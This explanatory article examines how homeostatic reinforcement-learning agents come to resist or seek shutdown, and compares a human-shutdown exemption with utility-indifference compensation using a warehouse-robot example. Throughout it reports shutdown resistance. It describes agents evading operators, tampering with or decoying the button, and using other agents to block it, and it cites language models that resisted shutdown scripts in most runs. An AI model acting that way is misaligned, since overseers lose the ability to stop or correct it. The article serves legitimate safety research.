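# Exempting human-initiated shutdown from an agent's homeostatic penalties

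## What does a homeostatic agent lose when a human switches it off?

A homeostatic agent is an artificial agent whose reward depends on how close its internal variables, such as battery charge or motor temperature, are to target values. The idea comes from physiology, where homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and water content within narrow limits. Researchers build such agents to model animal behaviour and to make robots that can look after themselves. Many designs reduce the agent's reward if it stops functioning, which gives it a reason to resist being switched off by a human. A designer can try to remove that reason with an exemption, a rule that cancels the penalties whenever a human causes the stop. Judging this rule requires knowing what the agent would otherwise lose, which depends on the details of its reward.

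### Drives and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to raise the expected sum of future rewards. Most versions discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps counts for about 0.35 now.

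The theory leaves the choice of reward to the designer, and Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, complain that designers mostly make it arbitrarily. Homeostatic reinforcement learning derives the reward from the agent's own body instead. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out the formulation that much later work follows. They describe the body as a list of internal variables h₁, …, h_N, each with a set point hᵢ*, its target value. The drive D is a single number that measures how far the variables are from their set points:

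D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, which makes the drive rise more steeply the further the body is from its set point. If n = 4, m = 2 and battery charge is the only variable, D is the square of the shortfall. Charging from 20 points below the set point to 10 below then cuts the drive by 300, and charging the last 10 points cuts it by 100. Similarly, food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a fed one.

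Designers commonly turn the drive into a reward in two ways. One is to penalise its level, so that the reward at each step is −D. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) derives a reward of this kind by asking what an agent should maximise to stay alive as long as possible. Its agent lived on a three-by-three grid with a battery charge E between 0 and 100, which fell by 1 at every step and rose by 5 when the agent ate the right object. The agent's chance of surviving a step was exp(−(E − 60)²/1000), halved if it had eaten the wrong object, and its reward was the logarithm of that chance. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving every step, so an agent that collects the most reward also has the best chance of surviving for a long time. If the agent has not eaten a wrong object, the reward is −(E − 60)²/1000, which is 0 at a charge of 60, −0.9 at 30 and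 −3.6 on an empty battery, and is never positive.

Keramati and Gutkin use the other form, drive reduction, in which the reward is D before the action minus D after it. If Yoshida's agent raised its charge from 30 to 35, its drive would fall from 0.9 to 0.625. Drive reduction would give it a reward of +0.275, whereas the level penalty would still penalize it by 0.625 for being at 35.

The two forms look very different, yet Keramati and Gutkin proved that they favour the same behaviour, provided the agent discounts the future. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) gives the link in one line. If V is the discounted total of drive reductions, J the discounted total of drive levels and D₀ the drive at the start, then

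V = D₀ + ln(γ) · J

Since ln(γ) is negative for γ below 1, the policy with the largest V is the one with the smallest J. At γ = 1 the logarithm is zero and J drops out. An undiscounted agent whose drive climbs from 4 to 9 and falls back to 4 collects −5 and then +5, for a total of zero, the same as an agent that goes from 4 to its set point and back. In practice, drive reduction seems to be the better training signal. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared reward definitions from earlier studies on an agent that had to learn continuous motor control, and drive reduction performed best.

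This equivalence holds for agents that run indefinitely or finish at their set point, but it fails when somebody stops the agent partway. Consider an agent with a charge of 30 and a drive of 0.9. Under the level penalty, it receives a penalty of 0.9 at every step it stays there, so it benefits from being stopped. Under drive reduction, the same agent receives no penalty for staying there, but being stopped makes it lose the 0.9 reward it could still have gained by recharging.

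### Why stopping carries a penalty

The practical reason for homeostatic design is to build robots that can run for a long time without supervision. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, mention household robots that must fit charging, temperature control and the replacement of parts around the housework. Other researchers hope for more, including robots with something like feelings. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, call avoiding death the most fundamental goal of life and propose a "mortal agent" that would develop its other goals, including curiosity, from that one. This is a hypothesis about how such an agent would learn, and they have not tested it in an experiment so far.

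A level penalty on its own can give an agent a reason to end its episode early. The penalty's best possible value is 0, so each step spent away from the set point lowers the agent's total reward, and ending the episode stops the losses. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes the extreme case, where an optimal agent in a known environment heads for shutdown because rewards are negative everywhere except at a shutdown state, where the reward is zero. A designer who wants a robot to last can prevent this with a survival penalty, a negative reward that the agent receives when it stops functioning.

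Not every homeostatic agent receives a separate penalty for dying. In the 2024 nutrition study, a simulated four-legged animal had to keep two nutrients near 0, and the episode ended in "death" if either left the range from −1 to 1, with no added penalty. The reward was 100 times the reduction in squared distance from the set point, minus small penalties for posture and effort. An animal that starved from the set point to the edge of the range in one nutrient had therefore already lost 100 (before discounting) by the time it died. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) also ends an episode when an agent's energy leaves its permitted range.

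This works for slow deaths. But a forklift can crush a robot with a full battery, and a drive that tracks only charge would not register that, or a human switching the robot off. A designer who wants the robot to avoid forklifts has a good reason to add a survival penalty for any stop, and that penalty also covers human shutdown unless someone writes in an exception.

### Two reasons to resist the switch

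In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formulation, discussed in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This is difficult because an agent has a reason to prevent the press if it expects to do better by running, and a reason to cause it if it expects to do better by stopping.

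Thornley proves a version of that second sentence from six assumptions about the agent's preferences. Thorstad doubts that the result supports much alarm about existential catastrophe. He also points out that some replies to Thornley deny the assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what happens afterwards. This assumption seems to hold for a typical homeostatic agent, because its reward has terms for charge, work and perhaps survival, but none for leaving the button alone.

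A homeostatic agent with a survival penalty has two reasons to prevent a human from switching it off. It would incur the penalty, and it would lose any reward it could have collected by continuing to run. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) similarly distinguishes self-preservation as an end in itself from self-preservation as a means to other ends. Any agent with a goal may have the second reason, since a machine that is off can't achieve most goals, while the designer adds the first by including a survival penalty.

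The prospect of losing unfinished work may be enough to make an agent resist shutdown, even without a homeostatic penalty. In a study reviewed by Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad reads these results cautiously, with good reason. The experimenters had told the models to finish a task, and when a DeepMind team later spelled out how to comply, resistance disappeared in the three models it tried. Still, an unfinished task and an unclear request were enough to produce resistance in models that had no battery to protect.

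A small example helps separate the two reasons. A warehouse robot has 10 steps left in its shift. At each step it receives a reward of 1 for moving goods and loses c because its charge is below the set point. This penalty is the level form of the homeostatic reward. If the robot stops functioning before the shift ends, it loses 20. At the end of the shift it docks without penalty. For simplicity, the charge stays constant and the robot does not discount future rewards. Under Yoshida's formula, c = 0.3 corresponds to a charge of about 43, and c = 1.5 to a charge of about 21. The survival penalty of 20 is illustrative.

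The value of continuing is the robot's expected total reward from now on if no human intervenes, which is 10 × (1 − c). If an operator switches the robot off now, it gets −20 and no further reward.

| | c = 0.3 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 7 | −5 |
| Total if switched off now | −20 | −20 |
| Advantage of preventing shutdown | 27 | 15 |

Resisting shutdown leaves the two robots 27 and 15 better off, which is a large gain when a robot earns a reward of 1 per step. Even if a robot could escape the operator only by driving around the warehouse for the rest of the shift, doing no work, it would end the shift at −3 with c = 0.3 or −15 with c = 1.5. Both are better than the −20 it gets if switched off, so a robot that maximises this reward will spend the whole shift running away if it has to. If the operator has only a one-in-ten chance of pressing the switch, preventing the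 press is still worth 2.7 to one robot and 1.5 to the other, more than either earns from a step of work.

For the robot with c = 0.3, the 27-point margin consists of the 20-point penalty plus 7 points of future reward. The robot with c = 1.5 loses half a point with every step it works, so continuing is worth −5 to it. It resists shutdown only because the penalty is larger than that loss.

### The exemption

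The obvious repair is to leave the penalty in place for forklifts and flat batteries and take it out for people. In code the exemption could look like this:

```
if human_caused_intervention:
    homeostatic_penalty = 0
    survival_penalty = 0
reward = task_reward - homeostatic_penalty - survival_penalty
```

An intervention here means a human pausing, permanently shutting down or modifying the agent. If the warehouse robot runs its battery flat, it still loses 20. If an operator presses the off switch, the robot receives no penalty for stopping or for its charge level afterwards. The rule needs a reliable signal of who caused the stop, such as a flag set by the switch. It does not compensate the robot for the goods it would have moved, unlike utility indifference, an older design that *Human Control* (2023) describes as giving the agent a compensatory reward tuned so that it neither seeks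 nor avoids shutdown.

The exemption combines ideas from two literatures that have had little contact. Work on homeostatic agents provides the drive and the idea that an agent should keep itself going, but its experiments are mostly about food and energy. In the nutrition study, for example, an episode ended only when the agent died or time ran out, never because a person switched the agent off. Work on shutdown does cover being switched off, but it usually takes the agent's goals as given. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for making an agent accept shutdown that is meant to work with any goal, which would include a homeostatic one. Recent tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) deal with language-model agents. One of the few pieces to start from the robot's side is *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, an undated essay by the Edinburgh computer scientist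 Robert Fisher. He argues that self-preservation, engineered properly, need not endanger humans.

Nobody appears to have tested an agent trained with exactly this rule; searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found no published example. The closest design is the shutdown-seeking agent in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, whose reward is zero in the shutdown state no matter who causes the shutdown. Conclusions about the exemption therefore come from working through the rewards, as with the warehouse robot, and from experiments on similar designs.

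## Does removing the penalty make the agent indifferent to shutdown?

Removing the penalty makes an agent indifferent to shutdown only if the agent expects zero total reward from continuing. When an operator switches off a robot under the exemption, the robot receives no penalty and no further reward, so shutdown has a value of 0. The robot is therefore worse off being shut down if it expected a positive total from the rest of its shift, and better off if it expected a negative one.

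For the warehouse robot, with 10 steps left and a reward of 1 per step for moving goods, the figures become:

| | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing | 7 | 0 | −5 |
| Total after an exempt shutdown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of preventing shutdown | 7 | 0 | −5 |

The exemption reduces the advantage of preventing shutdown by 20 points at any charge. The charged robot (c = 0.3) still does 7 points better by staying on, so it has a reason to resist. The depleted robot (c = 1.5) now does 5 points better if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to bring about shutdown. The robot is indifferent only at c = 1, where the penalty for low charge cancels the reward for moving goods. Under Yoshida's survival formula, c = 1 corresponds to a charge of about 28.4. At 29 the robot would do slightly better by staying on, and at 28 by stopping.

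The exemption still gives the charged robot less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose evading the operator takes k steps, during which the robot moves no goods. It then ends the shift with a reward of 7 − k, so it gains from evasion only if k is less than 7. With the survival penalty in place, it gained even if evasion took the whole shift. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the operator is about to press the switch, preventing the press is now worth 0.7. That is less than the 1 the robot gives up by missing a step of work, so it keeps working.

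The value of continuing shrinks as the shift runs out, and for the charged robot it is only 0.7 at the last step. It also depends on what the robot can do. If the depleted robot could return to its set point by spending two steps on a charger, it would lose 3 points while charging and then earn 8, for a total of 5. It would then have a reason to resist shutdown at the same battery level. Even if a designer got the value of continuing to zero at one moment, it would probably be nonzero a few steps later.

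### Level penalties and drive reduction

Without its reward for work, the warehouse robot would have only the level penalty. Its reward at any step would be at most 0, so continuing would never be worth more than 0 and the robot would never lose by an exempt shutdown. It would be indifferent to shutdown if it expected to stay at its set point for the rest of the shift. Otherwise it would gain 3 points from shutdown when c = 0.3 and 15 points when c = 1.5.

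Yoshida's formula helps explain this, because its reward is the logarithm of the probability of survival. Setting the penalty to zero therefore treats a switched-off robot as if it were certain to survive, and a running robot can at best equal that reward.

The result is different if the agent maximises its probability of survival directly. *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* (Yoshida, 2018) defines the objective as the probability of surviving over many steps. This objective has no separate penalty to remove, so the designer has to decide whether a human shutdown counts as death (a score of 0) or survival (a score of 1). If the agent has a 90% chance of surviving the shift, a shutdown lowers its expected score by 0.9 if it counts as death and raises it by 0.1 if it counts as survival.

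With drive reduction, which rewards a fall in the drive, the programmer faces a similar choice, because an instruction to cancel the homeostatic penalty has two natural readings. Suppose an agent's drive is 6 now and will be 1 after one more step, when its run ends. Continuing gives a reward of 5. If an operator shuts the agent down first, the programmer could freeze the drive at 6, which gives a reward of 0. Or the programmer could set the drive to zero and apply the usual formula, which gives a reward of 6, as if the agent had just reached its set point.

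| Reward form | Value of continuing | Exempt shutdown pays | Effect of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level penalty | −1 | 0 | gains 1 |
| Drive reduction, drive frozen | 5 | 0 | loses 5 |
| Drive reduction, drive set to zero | 5 | 6 | gains 1 |

The discounted version explains why two of these rows end in the same number. Write D₀ for the present drive and D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on for the drives at later steps. Each later drive enters the total twice. It counts against the agent at the step when the agent reaches it, and in the agent's favour one step later, discounted by a further factor γ, when the agent leaves it. Adding these up gives

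V = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the value of continuing is the present drive minus a weighted average of later drives. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. If an agent's drive falls from 6 to 1 at the next step and stays there, the value of continuing is 5. If the agent needs two extra steps to reach the charger and its drive stays at 6 during those steps, the value is 4.05.

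If the programmer freezes the drive at shutdown, the agent is indifferent only when its present drive equals the weighted average of its later drives. If the programmer sets the drive to zero instead, the agent receives a reward of D₀ for shutdown, which exceeds its return from continuing by exactly that average. The average can't be negative, so an exempt shutdown never leaves this agent worse off either. The average equals the discounted total of level penalties multiplied by 1 − γ, so zeroing the drive gives the agent the same preference as a level penalty.

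Keramati and Gutkin point out that, without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last values of the drive. If the drive is frozen at shutdown, its value at that moment becomes the last one. A robot that lets its battery run down while working, and is shut down before its planned recharge, has already been penalized for the rise in its drive and loses the reward for lowering it again.

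Depletion can therefore push an agent toward shutdown or away from it, depending on the reward. A depleted agent gains the most from an exempt shutdown under a level penalty, but under drive reduction with a frozen drive, it loses the most if it is within reach of a charger. The simulated animal that Yoshida and colleagues trained to balance two nutrients earned 100 times the reduction in its squared distance from the set point. If it were 0.8 away in one nutrient, with food nearby, it would lose up to 64 points, before discounting, from a shutdown that froze its drive. Since drive reduction seems to be the better training signal, designers are likely to face this choice in practice.

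### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a more general result about the sign of an agent's rewards. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, which may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no further action. If AIXI gives a probability of 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other, its estimated chance of death is the remaining 0.1.

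They then show that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't need to be given this zero explicitly, because the missing probability adds nothing to the expected sum of rewards. An exempt shutdown has the same structure, with no penalty for entering it and no reward afterwards, so the results that follow apply to it fairly directly.

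If rewards are never negative, a version of the agent that knows its true environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action has a value above zero. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome under the usual reward range of 0 to 1, and the best under a range of −1 to 0. Shifting the range changes the agent's behaviour because it changes the reward only while the agent is alive, and the reward for being dead stays at 0. Adding the same constant to every reward normally leaves an agent's best behaviour unchanged.

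This could easily happen by accident with the warehouse robot. Suppose an engineer subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, perhaps to keep the numbers in a convenient range. The charged robot's value of continuing falls from 7 to −3. Every route through the full shift loses the same 10 points, so the robot would still choose the same one, but it now does better if an operator switches it off.

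The theorems cover rewards that all have the same sign. The warehouse robot gets a positive reward for work and a negative one for low charge, and drive reduction produces positive rewards at some times and negative rewards at others. For these agents, the incentive to seek or avoid shutdown depends on the sign of the expected total reward.

Martin and colleagues also studied how the agent, AIXI, learns about its environment. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its world is safe, because it can never observe its own death, the one event that could prove otherwise. Over time, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it takes goes to zero, even if the real chance does not, though it may still expect other actions to kill it. An agent that never expected a shutdown would have no reason to guard its switch, but this result may not carry over to real robots. AIXI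 cannot run on any real computer and has only one life to learn from. Engineers usually train robots over many episodes, and if some end in shutdown, the training data will contain the evidence that AIXI lacks.

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards so that an agent does better by terminating itself than by continuing to run. It would then terminate itself once it was competent enough, before it could become more dangerous. They admit that such an agent would itself be a hazard and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its run would be hard. The depleted robot poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

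### Why useful agents are rarely indifferent

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, gives reasons to expect that tuning the rewards until continuing is worth zero won't work for a useful agent. He proves three theorems about an agent's preferences, which apply whether or not the agent maximises a reward.

The First Theorem concerns situations in which the agent can affect only the chance that someone presses its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Suppose the chances of a press are then 50%, 10% and 90%. With the exemption in place, the warehouse robot's expected totals are:

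| | Charged (c = 0.3) | Depleted (c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Try to prevent the press | 6.3 | −4.5 |
| Try to cause the press | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Thornley proves that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause it if it prefers to shut down. Most of the conditions are mild. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on which other options are available. It must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. It must also be indifferent to moving probability between two outcomes it ranks equally, and to having tampered with the button in itself. The warehouse robot meets all six conditions because it ranks its options by expected reward alone.

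This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows how rare such a lack of preference is. It also assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If such an agent is indifferent between X and Y, then anything it prefers to X it also prefers to Y. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to lengthen or shorten its run.

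The warehouse robot's indifference at c = 1 is just as fragile. One more crate would raise the value of continuing from 0 to 1, so the robot would do better by staying on. It would stay indifferent only if it placed no value on the extra crate, which would make it of little use in a warehouse.

Tampering with a shutdown button usually takes time or energy, so an agent might have a preference about shutdown and still leave the button alone. The Third Theorem shows that, under similar conditions, an agent with even a little patience will in some cases give up part of its goal now to prevent or cause a later press. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. In Thornley's example, a fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, a preference that requires little patience. If someone is going to shut it down at the second step, it will give up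 the 50 facts and spend the first step preventing the shutdown, provided that it can then discover the 101.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how people can interrupt AI agents, restates this as a trade-off in which the discrimination and patience that make an agent useful can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button. Thornley considers making agents impatient by having them discount future rewards heavily. He calls this promising but points out that it would also make them less useful.

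In the warehouse example, no discount factor γ makes the robot both leave its switch alone and recharge its battery. Suppose an operator is about to press the switch and the charged robot can prevent it by giving up one step of work. The remaining shift is worth 7 to the robot without discounting and about 4.6 with γ = 0.9. Both are more than the step is worth, so the robot prevents the shutdown. It leaves the switch alone only if γ is below about 0.3. Now suppose the depleted robot could return to its set point by spending a single step on the charger. It would give up 1 for missing a step of work and save 1.5 at every later step, which is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.4.

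Another option is to penalize the robot for touching the switch. A penalty of more than 7 would outweigh what the charged robot gains by staying on. Thornley worries that nobody could be confident that an aversion learned in training was general or strong enough. An agent trained not to block the button might still mislead the operator, build a decoy button or get another agent to do the blocking. In deployment it might also find an opportunity worth much more than 7. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, whom *The Law of Stop* cites, argue that the penalty for evading shutdown would have to be infinitely larger than the rewards for the task.

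Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out the effect of being asked. An agent told to shut down learns that somebody expects harm if it continues. If it cares about the harm, or about what people want, it may then prefer to stop. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. The objection is reasonable for agents whose goals include human welfare, but weaker for a homeostatic agent. If the operator reaches for the switch because a colleague is standing in the robot's path, the robot's reward still depends only on crates and charge, and continuing is still worth 7. The request would matter if it indicated something the reward measures, such as a battery fault.

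It may also be possible to give up completeness, which Thornley says he is exploring, so that an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, however much each contains. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this. The agents collected coins and could press a button to extend the episode. They learned to choose between episode lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they had.

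Thorstad objects to how much a neutral agent gives up. In one example, an agent could extend its run from two steps to five and collect both coins, but a neutral agent takes the short run half the time. It would do the same if the longer run contained a thousand coins. Whether neutrality is worth this loss depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown and how much damage that resistance could do. The exemption cannot produce this kind of neutrality by itself, because the warehouse robot still ranks all outcomes by a single number, which makes its preferences complete.

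### Do bounded goals already make an agent interruptible?

Roland Pihlakas is more optimistic in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. He argues that homeostatic agents are naturally corrigible (open to human correction) and interruptible because their goals are bounded. An agent told to make 100 paperclips makes about 100 and then rests, as long as its other needs are met. It is designed on the assumption that people may change its set points, so it has little reason to plan far ahead. Once it reaches equilibrium, it has no strong incentive to stop people from giving it new tasks.

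The table shows the warehouse robot's value of continuing for 10 steps under a level penalty, with and without a reward for work. An exempt shutdown has a value of 0 in every case.

| | No reward for work | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| At the set point (c = 0) | 0 | 10 |
| c = 0.3 | −3 | 7 |
| c = 1.5 | −15 | −5 |

Pihlakas is right about the robot in the top left. It has everything it needs and nothing to do, so it loses nothing by being shut down under the exemption. Without the exemption, the survival penalty of 20 would apply, and the robot would do 20 points better by preventing shutdown. Its indifference also depends on the battery holding its charge. If the battery drains, the value of continuing drops below zero and the robot does better by stopping. Pihlakas himself notes that satisfied needs can return, and gives the human need for novelty as an example.

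The reward for work has a larger effect. A robot rewarded for moving goods loses 10 points if it is shut down at its set point, more than it loses at c = 0.3. Meeting its homeostatic needs increases the loss because those needs were the only thing reducing the value of its shift. Pihlakas recognises part of this difficulty. He lists balancing interruptibility against getting work done as an open problem, along with goals that have no upper limit, and suggests that operators might slow down an important system gradually instead of stopping it outright.

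Some of the disagreement may come from how terms are defined. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (2025), a later post by Pihlakas, defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates changes to its objectives, and an interruptible agent as one that tolerates changes other agents deliberately make to its environment. Neither definition mentions shutdown, so a robot could accept a new set point for its battery, or let a worker move its crates, and still do better by staying on.

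The same post points out that goals based on squared distance from a set point have a maximum score of 0 but no minimum. Under a level penalty, the agent can never lose by an exempt shutdown because no score is higher than 0, but a badly depleted agent could have a very strong reason to seek one because its score can be arbitrarily low. Under drive reduction with a frozen drive, a large deficit gives the agent a correspondingly strong reason to stay on, because it can still earn a large reward by reducing that deficit.

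Pihlakas also suggests giving the agent goals such as being agreeable and not harming its operators, which he describes as a persistent partial off switch. If the robot got more than 10 points for being agreeable, it would let the operator press the switch even when it was at its set point with a full shift ahead. But that goal would work just as well in a robot with no homeostatic reward.

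## What does utility indifference pay the agent instead?

When someone shuts the agent down, utility indifference gives it the reward it expected from continuing. If an operator switches the robot off with ten steps left, it receives 7 if charged and −5 if depleted. Under the exemption, it receives 0 in both cases. If the compensating reward is correct, it removes the incentives to seek or avoid shutdown that remain under the exemption, but calculating it requires an estimate of the robot's future reward.

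### A finger on the detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with a story about an AI whose motives its builders do not fully understand. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the machine at the first sign that it is turning against its builders. This offers little protection against a very capable machine, which would deal with the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong suggested making the machine value an explosion exactly as much as success. It might still turn on its builders, but it would probably leave the explosives alone, because disarming them would only give its plan more ways to fail.

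Indifference therefore doesn't make a machine behave well. It keeps the switch working for the people who may need it.

The builders could set the value of an explosion by hand only if they knew how much the machine valued defection. If they knew that, as Armstrong points out, they would simply make defection worthless to it. His method avoids the problem by correcting the machine's utility function, which gives a number to every way the world could go. (For the warehouse robot, this number is its total reward.) He picks an event with two outcomes, one of which sets off the explosives, and groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event. Within each group, the worlds with an explosion get a corrected utility:

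v = u − U(explosion) + U(no explosion)

Here u is the original utility of a world, and each U is the expected utility of the worlds in the group with that outcome. If the charged robot's utility is −20 after an explosion and would otherwise be 7, the corrected utility of an explosion is −20 + 20 + 7 = 7.

Armstrong's correction has an advantage over the exemption because it doesn't require understanding the machine's goals. Suppose an engineer mistypes the reward for moving goods as 10 instead of 1. The charged robot's value of continuing is now 97, so it would lose 97 points in an exempt shutdown and have a very strong reason to resist. Armstrong's correction would give it 97 points to offset the loss.

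Armstrong wanted the event to be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. An operator's decision is different because a robot can hide from the operator or annoy them. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this kind of event riggable, meaning that the agent can change its probability through its actions.

### The compensation formula

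Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, adapted the method to a shutdown button that the agent might tamper with. They set five requirements for the agent's utility function:

1. It must give the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It must not give the agent a reason to prevent the press.
3. It must not give the agent a reason to press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
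4. It must give the agent a reason to build subagents (other programs or agents that act for it) only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

The exemption fails the second requirement for the charged robot and the third for the depleted one.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and acts again. A normal utility, U_N, applies if nobody presses the button. A shutdown utility, U_S, applies if somebody does, and it scores how well the agent shuts down.

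The simplest design gives the agent a fixed payoff for shutting down, and the exemption does this with a payoff of 0. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up some reward to prevent the button press if the payoff is too low, and to cause it if the payoff is too high. Suppose the charged warehouse robot faces a 50% chance of a press, which it can lower to 10% or raise to 90%. Tampering carries a penalty of 1 point if the robot stays on and none if it is shut down. The robot will lower the chance if the shutdown payoff is below 4.75 and raise it if the payoff is above 7.25. A smaller penalty requires a more exact payoff. If the penalty is only 0.1, the robot will leave the chance alone only if the payoff is between 6.775 and 7.025.

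Even a payoff of exactly 7 soon stops matching the charged robot's value of continuing. Halfway through the shift that value is 3.5, so a payoff of 7 would give the robot a reason to seek shutdown. Soares and colleagues make the same point with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. It now has more to lose from shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent it. An agent that suffers a setback may want someone to press the shutdown button.

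Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same pattern in a simulated car factory. The agent earned 2 for each petrol car until people pressed a button to stop petrol production, and lost 2 for each one after that. Each electric car initially earned it 1, both before and after the press. At each step, the agent could build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Holtman then varied the post-press reward for an electric car from 0.5 to 3.5. The agent lobbied for a later press at every value below 2 and for an earlier one at every value above 2. At 2, where it could earn as much after the press as before, it did not lobby.

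The compensation of Soares and colleagues replaces the fixed payoff with one that depends on the agent's situation. If the agent has taken action a, and someone then presses the button, it receives its shutdown utility plus

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term is the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The second is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Soares and colleagues describe the first as a bonus that removes any reason to prevent the press, and the second as a penalty that removes any reason to cause it.

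For the warehouse robot, the first term is the value of continuing and the second is whatever the reward rules give it for being switched off:

| | Value of continuing | Reward for shutdown alone | Compensation | Total at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charged, with exemption | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Charged, survival penalty kept | 7 | −20 | 27 | 7 |
| Depleted, with exemption | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
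| Depleted, survival penalty kept | −5 | −20 | 15 | −5 |

The total at shutdown equals the value of continuing in every row, with or without the exemption. Compensation alone cancels the survival penalty, so a designer who uses it doesn't need the exemption. The exemption makes only one of the formula's two corrections. It removes the −20 for being switched off but doesn't compensate the agent for the lost shift.

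With compensation, the charged robot expects a total of 7 whether the chance of a press is 10%, 50% or 90%. If it spends 1 point on tampering, its value of continuing and its compensation both fall to 6, so it ends up a point worse off whatever the operator does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent in their model will never accept any cost to its normal utility just to change the probability of a press.

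This indifference is also much less fragile than the exemption's. Under the exemption, the robot with c = 1 was indifferent to shutdown until it had one more crate to move. With compensation, the extra crate raises both the value of continuing and the payment to 1, so the robot stays indifferent.

Compensation doesn't weaken the agent's reason to shut down properly, because the amount doesn't depend on what the agent does after the button is pressed. Suppose the robot is holding a crate when the operator presses the button. Its shutdown utility is 0 if it lowers the crate safely and −10 if it drops it. The robot expects to lower the crate, so its compensation is 7. Its total utility is 7 if it lowers the crate and −3 if it drops it.

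Writing a good shutdown utility is a separate problem. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is controlling heavy machinery on a building site when the shutdown signal comes. Stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built could keep parts of the agent running for days.

Their compensation meets the first requirement and, on a suitable reading, the fifth. It removes the incentive for the simple kinds of tampering described above, but Soares and colleagues show that it leaves incentives for other kinds and does not meet the fourth requirement.

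### Why the depleted robot must lose points

An exempt shutdown saves the robot with a low battery the 5 points it would lose by continuing to work. To remove this advantage, the designer has to deduct the 5 points anyway, as if the robot had worked to the end of the shift.

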